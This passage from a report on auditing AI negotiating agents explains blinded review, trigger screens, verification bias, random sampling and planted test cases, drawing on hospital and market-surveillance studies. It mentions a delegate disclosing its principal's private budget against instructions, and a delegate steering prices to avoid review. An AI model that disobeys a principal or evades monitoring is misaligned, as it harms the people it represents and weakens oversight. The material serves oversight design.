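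Another of the seven studies shows how hard it is to measure success. After a conference adopted a structured format, the share of complications that most participants called avoidable rose from 23% to 54%. Samost-Williams and colleagues treat this as better recognition of avoidable harm. The rise could also reflect hindsight bias, since no one knew how many of the complications really were avoidable.

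One Canadian hospital recorded 45 policy changes under its new format and none before it, but Churchill and colleagues found no quantitative data showing that patients benefited. The hospital's record is therefore not a reason to expect fewer faulty deals. An operator should still name a person and a deadline for each correction, because doing so takes little effort.

### Scoring each phase

Structured judgment review, which British hospitals use to examine deaths, divides a patient's care into phases, such as the first 24 hours, ongoing care and care around an operation. The reviewer writes a short, explicit judgment of each phase, scores it from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), and then scores the care overall. Scoring each phase separately makes one bad moment less likely to distort the whole assessment or to be hidden by a good average. It does not remove outcome bias, because the reviewer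 still knows that the patient died.

A negotiation also has phases. A reviewer might score the reconstructed used-car deal like this:

| Phase | What the delegate did | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Recorded the deadline, the $24,000 limit and the request to keep the limit private | 4 |
| Search | Found five recent sales but contacted only one dealer | 3 |
| Disclosure | Revealed the limit at turn 3 | 1 |
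| Bargaining | Asked for a lower price without naming a figure or citing the sales | 2 |
| Closing | Accepted $21,500 with most of the week left | 2 |

Reviewers may score the same decision differently. In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anesthesiologists reviewed 48 reports and agreed more often than chance would explain on whether the care was appropriate and whether there was human error. But with so many ratings, even weak agreement is statistically significant, so this result doesn't show that they agreed strongly.

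Strong agreement would not prove that reviewers are right, either. *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* describes a study in which 30 physicians rated 319 cases, all with poor outcomes. Reviewers in such a study could agree perfectly because they share an outcome bias. An operator whose reviewers see only flagged deals has the same problem, so it should measure bias separately from agreement.

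### A procedure for reviewing deals

#### Hiding the result

In Caplan and colleagues' cases, the injury came after the care, so a researcher could change the injury and keep the care the same. But the price of a car is part of the decision to buy it, so a reviewer can't judge the delegate's acceptance at turn 7 without seeing the $21,500 offer. The operator can still hide the trigger, the deal score, the benchmark and every later turn. The reviewer can judge the offer against the five recent sales, because the delegate had those too.

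Software can easily reveal the log one turn at a time. At turn 3, the reviewer would see the instructions, the recent sales and the dealer's question about the budget, and would score the reply before learning that the dealer then asked for $22,900. A blinded review may take longer, since the reviewer doesn't know which part of the log matters. The experiments show that reviewers react to results they know about, which is a strong reason to hide the results, but none of the experiments measured whether blinded reviewers find more of the real faults in negotiations.

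#### Mixing in unflagged deals

A reviewer who knows every log comes from a trigger can guess that the result was bad. The operator can make the guess less reliable by adding unflagged deals, but this is expensive. In the 10,000-deal example, only 1% of unflagged deals are faulty. Adding one for every four flagged deals means 232 more reviews, which cost $4,640 and find about two faults worth $400 each. Even then, a reviewer who assumes every deal was flagged would be right 80% of the time.

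An equal mix of flagged and unflagged deals would hide the flag completely, but it would use up about $14,800, net, of the $25,200 that the screen gains. At $20 per review, an operator can therefore justify including only a small share of unflagged deals, and the better reason to include them is to estimate how many faults the triggers miss. An equal mix is affordable when an AI reviewer reads logs for a few cents each.

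#### Scoring before the price is revealed

The reviewer should submit a score for each phase before seeing the deal score and the benchmark, which takes no extra time. In van Sassen and colleagues' study, supervisors didn't change their scores on reflection, so preventing the bias is safer than relying on reviewers to correct it later.

Seeing the price can still help reviewers after they have scored the decision. In Brown and colleagues' tests, the note sometimes led a judge to correct a wrong verdict, and about a third of those corrections came from a real check that the judge had skipped. Reviewers should therefore be allowed to change a score after seeing the price, provided they cite a message or fact they had overlooked. The operator should keep both scores. If reviewers lower many scores after seeing bad prices and can rarely cite anything new, they are probably reacting to the price.

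#### Using a second reviewer

A second opinion on every flagged deal would double the cost of review, so it is cheaper to get one only when the first reviewer finds a fault. The reviewers in the threshold example recognize 80% of faults and wrongly fault 5% of sound deals. They review 533 deals and find fault with about 90, of which 22 are sound. If a second reviewer reads those 90 and a third decides the 35 or so on which the first two disagree, the extra reviews cost about $2,500. They remove 20 of the 22 wrong findings but also dismiss about three real faults worth $400 each. The extra reviews are therefore worth the money only if a wrong finding costs more than about $180.

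In that example a wrong finding cost $100, so one reviewer was enough. A second reviewer makes sense before the operator suspends a delegate or demands a penalty, because a mistake would then cost much more.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers make independent mistakes. They won't if both know the price or if the second has seen the first one's score. Two AI reviewers built on the same model may also share blind spots, so a different model or a person would make a better second reviewer.

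#### Recording dissent

If two reviewers disagree about turn 7, the file should contain both opinions and the reason for the final decision. Recording these takes a few minutes, and the disagreements may show where the standard for a competent process is unclear. No experiment covered here tests whether recording dissent improves later decisions.

Reviewers can judge differently when their names are attached to their decisions. *Removing anonymity protection and utilization review decisions* studied doctors who review medical claims for Taiwan's national health insurance, before and after they had to sign their decisions. Overly harsh decisions fell from 11% of cases to 3%, while overly lenient ones rose from 4% to 13%, so the total error rate stayed at about 15%. An operator who worries most about missed faults might keep reviewers anonymous to the provider, but should identify them in its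 own records to check their accuracy.

#### Testing reviewers for bias

An operator can repeat Caplan and colleagues' experiment on its own AI reviewer. The operator makes two copies of each of 100 logs, attaches a score for a good deal to one copy and a score for a bad deal to the other, and counts how often the reviewer's verdict changes. At the *OSWorld-Pro* prices, the 200 reviews would cost between $6 and $164. If the verdicts change often, the operator should hide the score from the reviewer.

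### Verdicts and what to do about them

A review should end with a cause as well as a score, because different causes call for different corrections.

| Verdict | Typical evidence | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Sound but unlucky | Good choices on the information available, with a shortage or a stubborn seller | Close the case and change nothing |
| Delegate at fault | The delegate broke a clear instruction or ignored evidence it had | Correct or replace the delegate, and search its other logs for the same fault |
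| Poor instructions | The delegate did what it was told, but the instructions were vague, contradictory or unwise | Rewrite them and check other deals that used them |
| Deceptive counterpart | A false claim that the delegate could not reasonably have checked | Dispute the deal and warn other delegates about the counterpart |
| Wrong benchmark | The comparison sales differ from this deal in some important way | Correct the benchmark and score the affected deals again |

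Caplan and colleagues let reviewers answer "impossible to judge", and the form should offer that option for deals with incomplete logs. Otherwise reviewers will have to guess, and the bad price will influence their guess.

#### When the delegate was unlucky

People often change their approach after bad luck. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* mentions evidence that basketball coaches tend to revise their strategy after a loss, even a narrow one that provides little evidence about the strategy.

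Language models can make the same mistake when they write lessons for later use. In *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), 11 models read a record of an earlier task, wrote a lesson from it and then, in a fresh session, chose a tool for the next run. In some records, the agent had sensibly used the more reliable of two tools, but the tool had failed by chance. After reading a lesson based on such a failure, the models chose the less reliable tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note. They did this even though they could see the full record of both tools' reliability.

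Telling the writer to judge the decision only on what was known beforehand reduced the figure to 7.5%. A neutral instruction that also let the writer say that nothing needed to change reduced it to 3.1%. The effect was small or absent in five of the models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. An operator that lets a model turn reviews into new instructions should give it the verdict first and make "no change" an explicit option.

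#### When the instructions were poor

*Agentic Interactions*, a University of Chicago study by Imas, Lee and Misra, shows how much results can depend on the person who instructs the delegate. Participants wrote instructions for AI agents that would buy or sell a 2020 Toyota Camry. A seller could trade the car in elsewhere for $18,000 and a buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so each pair had $4,000 to divide. Each participant wrote instructions for both roles and could test them in simulated negotiations as often as they liked. They all had the same goal, because their bonus depended on how much of the $4,000 their agents won.

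The AI agents' results varied at least as much as those of people negotiating directly, according to the abstract of *Agentic Interactions* (2026). Bronevetsky's (2026) notes on a talk by Imas attribute 73% of the variation to differences among the people the agents represented. Measured traits such as demographics and negotiating experience explained about 17%, and differences in the text of the instructions explained most of the rest. The agents had no information about these traits, so the traits could affect the results only through what people wrote. Changing the AI model made little difference.

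*Project Deal* seems to have found the opposite, since the choice of model mattered and instructions to bargain aggressively did not. But the Chicago participants wrote whole strategies, whereas Anthropic used short interviews and compared two models of very different strength. The two studies may also agree more than they appear to, because a seller's asking price is an instruction too. Aggressive sellers in *Project Deal* got about $6 more per item, almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices in the interview, so the asking price seems to have mattered more than the bargaining style.

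A reviewer can often tell whether the delegate or its instructions caused a bad choice by re-sampling the decision, first with standard instructions that have worked well before, and then with the original instructions and a different model. If the bad choice disappears only when the instructions change, correcting the model would waste effort. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* similarly measures competence by giving every agent a fixed objective and comparing its results with the predictions of bargaining theory. A run of poor deals calls for the same caution, because a delegate's average can fall when a few principals with bad instructions start to use it.

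#### The verdict on the used-car deal

The principal clearly asked the delegate to keep the limit private, so the principal's instructions did not cause the disclosure at turn 3. If the provider's system prompt required the delegate to answer every question fully, the two instructions conflicted, and the provider should rewrite its prompt. Otherwise the model is at fault. The reviewer should also fault the delegate, though less severely, for settling at turn 7 without using the recent sales.

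The dealer asked about the budget and took advantage of the answer, which is hard bargaining and not deception. Inventing a rival buyer would have been deception. The reviewer would then have to consider whether the delegate could have checked the claim, and might find both at fault.

The benchmark also needs checking. Suppose the car's equipment was worth $1,500 more than that of the five cars in the comparison. The benchmark would then be $20,500 and the score −1.05, so the price would not have triggered a review. The operator should correct the benchmark, but the verdict on turn 3 should stay the same because the delegate still disobeyed an instruction.

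If the original benchmark was right, the principal paid $2,500 too much. In the simulated negotiations, the disclosure accounted for $1,600 of this. The other $900 is less than one standard deviation, so it could be due to weak bargaining or to luck, and the reviewer should not blame the delegate for all of it. The operator should correct the disclosure, replay turn 3 to confirm that the correction works, and search the delegate's other logs for the same mistake, including logs of deals that ended at good prices.

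## Finding the failures that trigger no review

In the 10,000-deal example, reviewers open 928 flagged deals and find 109 faults. We know the screen misses another 91 only because the example fixed the total at 200. A real operator that reviews only flagged deals would find the same 109 faults whether the other 9,072 deals contained 10 faults or 1,000. The screen's sensitivity would be 92% in the first case and 10% in the second.

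An operator that calculates sensitivity from its review files will overestimate it. Every fault in the files came from a flagged deal, so sensitivity appears to be 109 out of 109, or 100%. Every deal that the reviewers cleared was also flagged, so specificity appears to be zero. The true figures are 55% and 92%. Medical researchers call this verification bias. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a study will overestimate sensitivity and underestimate specificity if only patients with a positive screen get the definitive test. The positive predictive value is still correct because it depends only on flagged deals.

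### How retuning goes wrong

The rule for setting a threshold needs a base rate, but the review files understate it because they omit faults that triggered no review. Suppose 2% of deals are faulty, but the operator finds only 109 faults in 10,000 deals. If the operator takes the base rate to be 1.1% and recalculates the threshold, reviews will then catch fewer faults, which will make the base rate look lower still.

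| | Threshold | Faults caught | Apparent base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −1.38 | 109 | 1.1% |
| First retuning | −1.79 | 77 | 0.8% |
| Second retuning | −2.02 | 60 | 0.6% |
| Third retuning | −2.19 | 49 | 0.5% |

After three retunings, the net gain has fallen from $25,200 to about $15,800. The operator may well believe the screen is improving, because its positive predictive value has risen from 12% to 26%. With these curves, the threshold never settles and moves further out with each recalculation.

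The operator can still use flagged deals for a more modest check, which is to compare the fault rate of deals just inside the threshold with the break-even rate of 5%. In the example, about 5.5% of deals scoring between −1.5 and −1.38 are faulty, so the threshold should stay where it is. But this check covers only scores near the threshold, so it can't detect reckless deals at very good prices or leaked passport numbers in deals at ordinary prices.

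### Hospital trigger tools

Hospitals have used triggers to search patient records for decades, and researchers have tried to measure how well they work. Usually, a nurse screens each record for triggers, such as an unplanned transfer to intensive care or an unplanned return to the operating room. A physician then reviews the records with triggers and decides whether there was an adverse event, meaning harm caused by the care rather than the illness.

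Two sets of triggers dominate the field. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, published in 1991, used 18. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement introduced its Global Trigger Tool in 2003, with more than 50 triggers and a usual limit of 20 minutes per record. Both sets are used to detect harm, which can occur even when care is good, so their accuracy doesn't directly show how well similar triggers would detect faulty deals. However, accuracy is difficult to measure in both settings.

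*Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* (Gutiérrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson, 2025) reviewed 100 studies from 37 countries and averaged the reported accuracy figures. The last column shows the share of unflagged records with no adverse events.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
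| Global Trigger Tool | 86.6% | 68.2% | 54.5% | 80.9% |
| Harvard method | 84.5% | 11.5% | 43.9% | 37.8% |

Two-thirds of the studies did not report a predictive value. The Global Trigger Tool figures come from about ten of the 75 studies that used it, and they are simple averages, so a small study counts as much as a large one.

The Harvard method's 11.5% specificity comes from a single study of 9,975 patients in 34 Madrid hospitals, and it can't be right for those patients as a whole. According to the Comunidad de Madrid's *Estudio sobre la seguridad de los pacientes en hospitales* (2022), the regional government's report on the same study, 1,187 patients had an adverse event and 8,788 had none on record. With a specificity of 11.5%, the screen would have flagged nearly 7,800 of those 8,788, but it flagged only 3,649 patients in total. If those included all 1,187 patients who had an adverse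 event, its specificity was 72%.

The likely explanation is verification bias. Only patients with a positive screen reached the second stage, where 42.2% of the records were found to contain adverse events. The published sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value together imply the same 42.2% prevalence, so the study probably calculated all three within the flagged group.

A recent example of this problem is *The ESINEA Study* (Dueñas Lopez, Fernández-Arroyo García and colleagues, 2026), which reports a sensitivity of 98% for a new trigger tool at a Madrid hospital. The screen flagged 504 of 870 patients, and the paper describes expert review of only those patients. Without a review of the other 366, no one can tell how many incidents the tool missed.

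#### A study that checked unflagged records

Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2019) did look at unflagged records in *The Harvard medical practice study trigger system performance in deceased patients*. The study took place at a hospital in Maastricht where nurses routinely screen the record of every patient who dies. The researchers drew 100 records from 2,182 deaths, 50 in which the nurses had found a trigger and 50 in which they hadn't. The same team of nurses screened all 100 again without seeing the earlier results, and a committee of specialists then reviewed every record.

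| Routine screening | Second screening | Records | Records with an adverse event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Trigger | 45 | 28 |
| Trigger | No trigger | 5 | 0 |
| No trigger | Trigger | 20 | 5 |
| No trigger | No trigger | 30 | 2 |

After scaling these counts up to all the deaths, Klein and colleagues report a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 58%. The 92% appears to describe the second screening, which missed two adverse events. Routine screening missed seven of the 35 adverse events in the sample, so it caught 80%. Its sensitivity across all the deaths would be lower still if nurses normally find triggers in fewer than half of the records. Klein and colleagues suspect that the nurses paid extra attention the second time because they were in a study. An operator that tests its reviewers during a special exercise could similarly overestimate how many failures they normally catch.

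The published margin of error for the sensitivity, 90% to 94%, is about what a review of all 2,182 records would give. But the estimate depends heavily on the two adverse events among the 30 records with no trigger in either screening. With a sample that small, the true rate of adverse events among such records could be anywhere from about 1% to 22%.

The two screenings agreed on 75 of the 100 records, which gives a kappa of 0.5 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Triggers that called for judgment were less consistent than factual ones. Nurses ticked "other patient complication" for five records in the first screening and 27 in the second. Software will compute the same deal score from the same data every time, but a language model that screens messages may give different results, so an operator should run the model twice on some of the logs.

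The Maastricht hospital also retuned one of its triggers. Until 2013, a related admission in the previous 12 months counted as a trigger. The hospital shortened the period to three months after finding in its own database that the trigger did not help to identify adverse events. The change made sense because the old version picked up many planned courses of chemotherapy. But the committee normally judges only flagged records, so the hospital was presumably comparing the trigger with other triggers, which can make a useful trigger look useless. For example, if 8% of the deals that a trigger flags are faulty, it looks poor beside an average of 12% for all flagged deals, but its rate is still well above the 1% among unflagged deals and also above the 5% at which a review is worthwhile.

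### Alerts that stopped working

A screen also misses failures when part of it is broken. The FCA's *Market Watch 79* describes three firms whose surveillance for market abuse had gaps for years.

Firm A bought a system that raised an insider-dealing alert only when a large price move coincided with news. No one had switched on the news feed, so the system produced no insider-dealing alerts for more than three years. The firm found out when the FCA asked about suspicious trading that the firm had never reported.

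Firm B wrote its own system to raise an alert if a corporate bond's price moved sharply within a set period after a trade. But because of a coding mistake, it raised one only if the firm also traded the bond on the day of the move. That made little difference for bonds that trade daily. But if a client bought a rarely traded bond on Monday, the price jumped on Wednesday, and the firm did not trade it that day, there was no alert. The firm suspected nothing because the system produced a reasonable number of alerts, some of them good enough to report to the FCA. It discovered the mistake when trading staff raised a concern about a case and the compliance team found no matching alert.

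At Firm C, orders from some clients who connected directly to a trading venue never reached the surveillance system. The firm kept receiving alerts from its other business, which may have falsely reassured it.

Firms B and C show why accurate alerts are weak evidence of good coverage. Hospital data can also combine accurate flags with many misses. *Validating adverse events in administrative healthcare data in Ireland* compared the codes that hospitals assign to admissions with a full review of the charts. When the codes indicated an adverse event, they were right 84.6% of the time, but they picked up only 38.1% of the admissions that had one.

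A delegate's screen could easily fail in the same ways. If it needs a recent comparable sale to compute a score, it may work well for popular cars but never flag a deal for a rare machine. The operator should therefore send any deal without a score to a person rather than treat it as normal.

### Sampling the unflagged deals

An operator can't take its number of missed failures from someone else's study. Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues (2022), in *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools*, combined 54 studies and found an average of 30 adverse events per 100 hospital admissions. But the rates varied so much that the expected range for a new study was 5 to 165. The operator has to review some of its own unflagged deals, and should choose them at random.

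Suppose the operator reviews 300 of the 9,072 deals and finds no faults. If the true fault rate is *r*, the chance of finding none in *n* deals is (1 − *r*)^*n*. This chance drops to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 deals. The clean sample is therefore consistent with a fault rate of about 1%, or some 91 missed failures. The example does contain 91 missed failures, so an operator with this screen would get a clean sample about one time in 20. From that sample, it could conclude only that sensitivity is probably above 55%.

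To show that the screen's sensitivity is above 90%, the operator would have to complete more than 2,000 reviews without finding a fault. At $20 each, the reviews would cost over $40,000, which is more than the operator gains from the screen.

#### Weighting the sample

The sample will usually contain some faults, and the expected number here is three. The operator can't add these directly to the 109 faults from flagged deals, because it reviewed every flagged deal but only 300 of the 9,072 unflagged ones. Each sampled deal therefore has to represent 30.24 unflagged deals.

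| | Reviewed | Faults found | Weight | Estimated faulty deals | Estimated sound deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 928 | 109 | 1 | 109 | 819 |
| Unflagged | 300 | 3 | 30.24 | 91 | 8,981 |

The estimated sensitivity is 109/(109 + 91), or about 55%, and the estimated specificity is 8,981/(8,981 + 819), or 92%. Without the weights, the estimates would be 97% and 27%.

The same method works if the operator reviews only some of the flagged deals. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an invented example of 500 people scanned for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Counting only the people who had biopsies gives a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%. To weight the results, we multiply the 50 cancers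 by 100/75 and the 5 cancers by 400/40, which gives about 67 and 50. Sensitivity then falls to 57%, and specificity rises to 91%.

Weighting assumes that the checked cases are typical of their group. People with normal scans who still have a biopsy may have had symptoms, which would make the estimate of missed cancers too high. The operator can avoid this bias by selecting unflagged deals at random, provided it keeps that sample separate from unflagged deals it reviewed for another reason, such as a complaint.

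These corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives, as the rest of the paper's title states, and three faults is very few. The true fault rate behind 3 in 300 could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.9%, which corresponds to a range from 19 missed failures and 85% sensitivity to 262 missed failures and 29% sensitivity. The operator can narrow this range by combining samples from several periods, as long as the delegate and the screen stay the same.

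#### Mistakes in reviewing the sample

Reviewers' mistakes matter much more in this sample than among flagged deals. The reviewers from the threshold example recognize 80% of faults and wrongly fault 5% of sound deals. In a sample of 300 with three faulty deals, they would report about 17 faults, 15 of them wrongly. Multiplying the reported faults by 30.24 would give an estimate of more than 500 missed failures, when there are only 91.

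A second reviewer should therefore check every fault found in the sample, and a third should settle disagreements. This would take about 30 extra reviews and leave one or two wrong findings alongside the two real ones, so the estimate would still be somewhat high. Reviewers also miss faults. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, a hospital committee found more adverse events when it reviewed the same records a second time.

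The operator also has to decide whether to count deals or faults. *Detección de eventos adversos en pacientes adultos hospitalizados* reports that the Global Trigger Tool had a sensitivity of 91.3% on 291 patient charts, yet a quarter of the adverse events had no trigger of their own. Similarly, a price trigger may send a deal to review for weak bargaining when the delegate also leaked a passport number. If the reviewer stops at the bargaining, the operator will count the deal as caught and miss the leak.

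#### Dividing a fixed number of reviews

If the operator has staff for only 928 reviews, each random review replaces the review of a flagged deal. The operator should skip reviews of the flagged deals closest to the threshold, since those are the least likely to be faulty.

| Random reviews | Flagged deals reviewed | Threshold | Faults found | Value of faults given up | Highest fault rate consistent with a clean sample |
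|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 928 | −1.38 | 109 | $0 | Unknown |
| 100 | 828 | −1.45 | 105 | $1,700 | 3% |
| 200 | 728 | −1.52 | 101 | $3,500 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 628 | −1.60 | 95 | $5,600 | 1% |

A sample of 300 costs more than a fifth of the screen's net gain, which is a lot to spend every time but can be worth spending once. If the true base rate is 4% and the operator assumes 2%, the wrong threshold loses about $7,900 on every 10,000 deals. A sensible plan is to review 300 random deals when a delegate or screen is new or has changed, and about 100 per 10,000 deals otherwise. The continuing sample also serves as the random audit that discourages a delegate from steering its prices into the unreviewed range.

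The sample is most useful for finding faults unrelated to price. If a delegate discloses private data in 3% of its deals, a random sample of 100 deals has a 95% chance of including at least one case.

Sampling more heavily just above the threshold helps only a little. Suppose the operator treats scores between −1.38 and −0.5 as a separate group and divides 300 reviews optimally between the two groups. The standard error of the estimated number of missed failures falls from 52 to 48, because many faulty deals have ordinary prices.

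An automated reviewer that reads every log would help more. One as accurate as the strong reviewer in the threshold example would pick out about 400 of the 9,072 unflagged deals, and 78 of those would be faulty. The operator would still need to check a small random sample of the deals that the automated reviewer cleared, since any faulty deals it missed would be among them.

### Planted cases and data checks

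A planted test case, an artificial deal with a known problem, can reveal within a day that a trigger has stopped working. Random sampling is slower. Firm A could have entered one suspicious trade with a matching news story and seen that no alert appeared. Firm B would have needed a more specific case, in which the price of a rarely traded bond moves on a day when no one trades it. The planted cases therefore have to cover unusual deals as well as typical ones.

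| Planted deal | Expected result | Problem it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Popular car with a score of −3 | Flag | A missing price feed or a broken calculation |
| Rare machine with a score of −3 and no similar sale that month | Flag | A rule that works only for common goods |
| One deal through each marketplace the delegate uses | An entry in the screen's records | A data source that never reaches the screen |
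| Good price, with a passport number in the messages | Flag from the text search | A search that is switched off or looks for the wrong format |

The operator should run these cases after every change to the screen or to any system that supplies its data, and leave them out of its statistics. They show whether the screen catches problems someone thought of, but not how many natural faults it misses. Planted faults are often easier to recognize, as Xu and Gao found with agent logs.

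Simple counts can expose missing data. If payment records show 10,000 deals and the screen has scored 9,400, the operator should find out what happened to the other 600. This check would have caught Firm C's problem. A long run of deals without flags can also point to a problem. If a screen normally flags 9.3% of deals, the chance of seeing no flags in 50 consecutive deals is less than 1%. The operator should count flags separately for each kind of goods, because the total would have looked normal at Firm B.

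The FCA asked nine investment banks how they test the systems that detect traders dealing ahead of a client's order. Most ran some kind of test every year, but about half focused mainly on calibrating parameters such as thresholds. Better thresholds would not have fixed a missing news feed, a coding mistake or a missing order feed.

### Comparing with complaints and other methods

Firms A and B both discovered their failures because someone outside the surveillance system noticed a suspicious case. An operator can use complaints and disputes in the same way. When a complaint or dispute leads to a confirmed fault, the operator should check whether another trigger had already flagged the deal and, if none had, find out why.

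These cases also give a rough estimate of the price trigger's sensitivity. If complaints lead to 20 confirmed faults and the trigger had flagged eight of those deals, its sensitivity for that kind of fault is about 40%. The estimate will be too high if principals complain mostly about terrible prices, which the trigger catches anyway, and too low if they complain mostly about late deliveries. Few principals notice a mediocre price, so complaints can't replace the random sample.

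A second screening method can reveal more missed events than a small spot check. In *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?*, Unbeck, Schildmeijer and colleagues (2013) had one team apply the Harvard method and another the Global Trigger Tool to the same 350 orthopedic admissions at a Swedish hospital. Physicians rechecked every tenth record in which the nurse had found no potential adverse event. In the records where nurses had found one, physicians added any events the nurses had missed. This added nine adverse events to the Global Trigger Tool team's count and none to the Harvard team's. The researchers then compared the two teams' results and found 43 events that the Global Trigger Tool team had missed and four that the Harvard team had missed.

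Eight of the 43 were cases of urinary retention, and one was a wrong operation. The Global Trigger Tool team was experienced, but its members came from other specialties and did not know the hospital's record system well. An operator could likewise have a second team or a different AI model screen the same few hundred deals, and then study every disagreement. Missed failures often share a cause, so an operator who finds one should search the other unflagged logs for the same pattern and consider adding a trigger for it.
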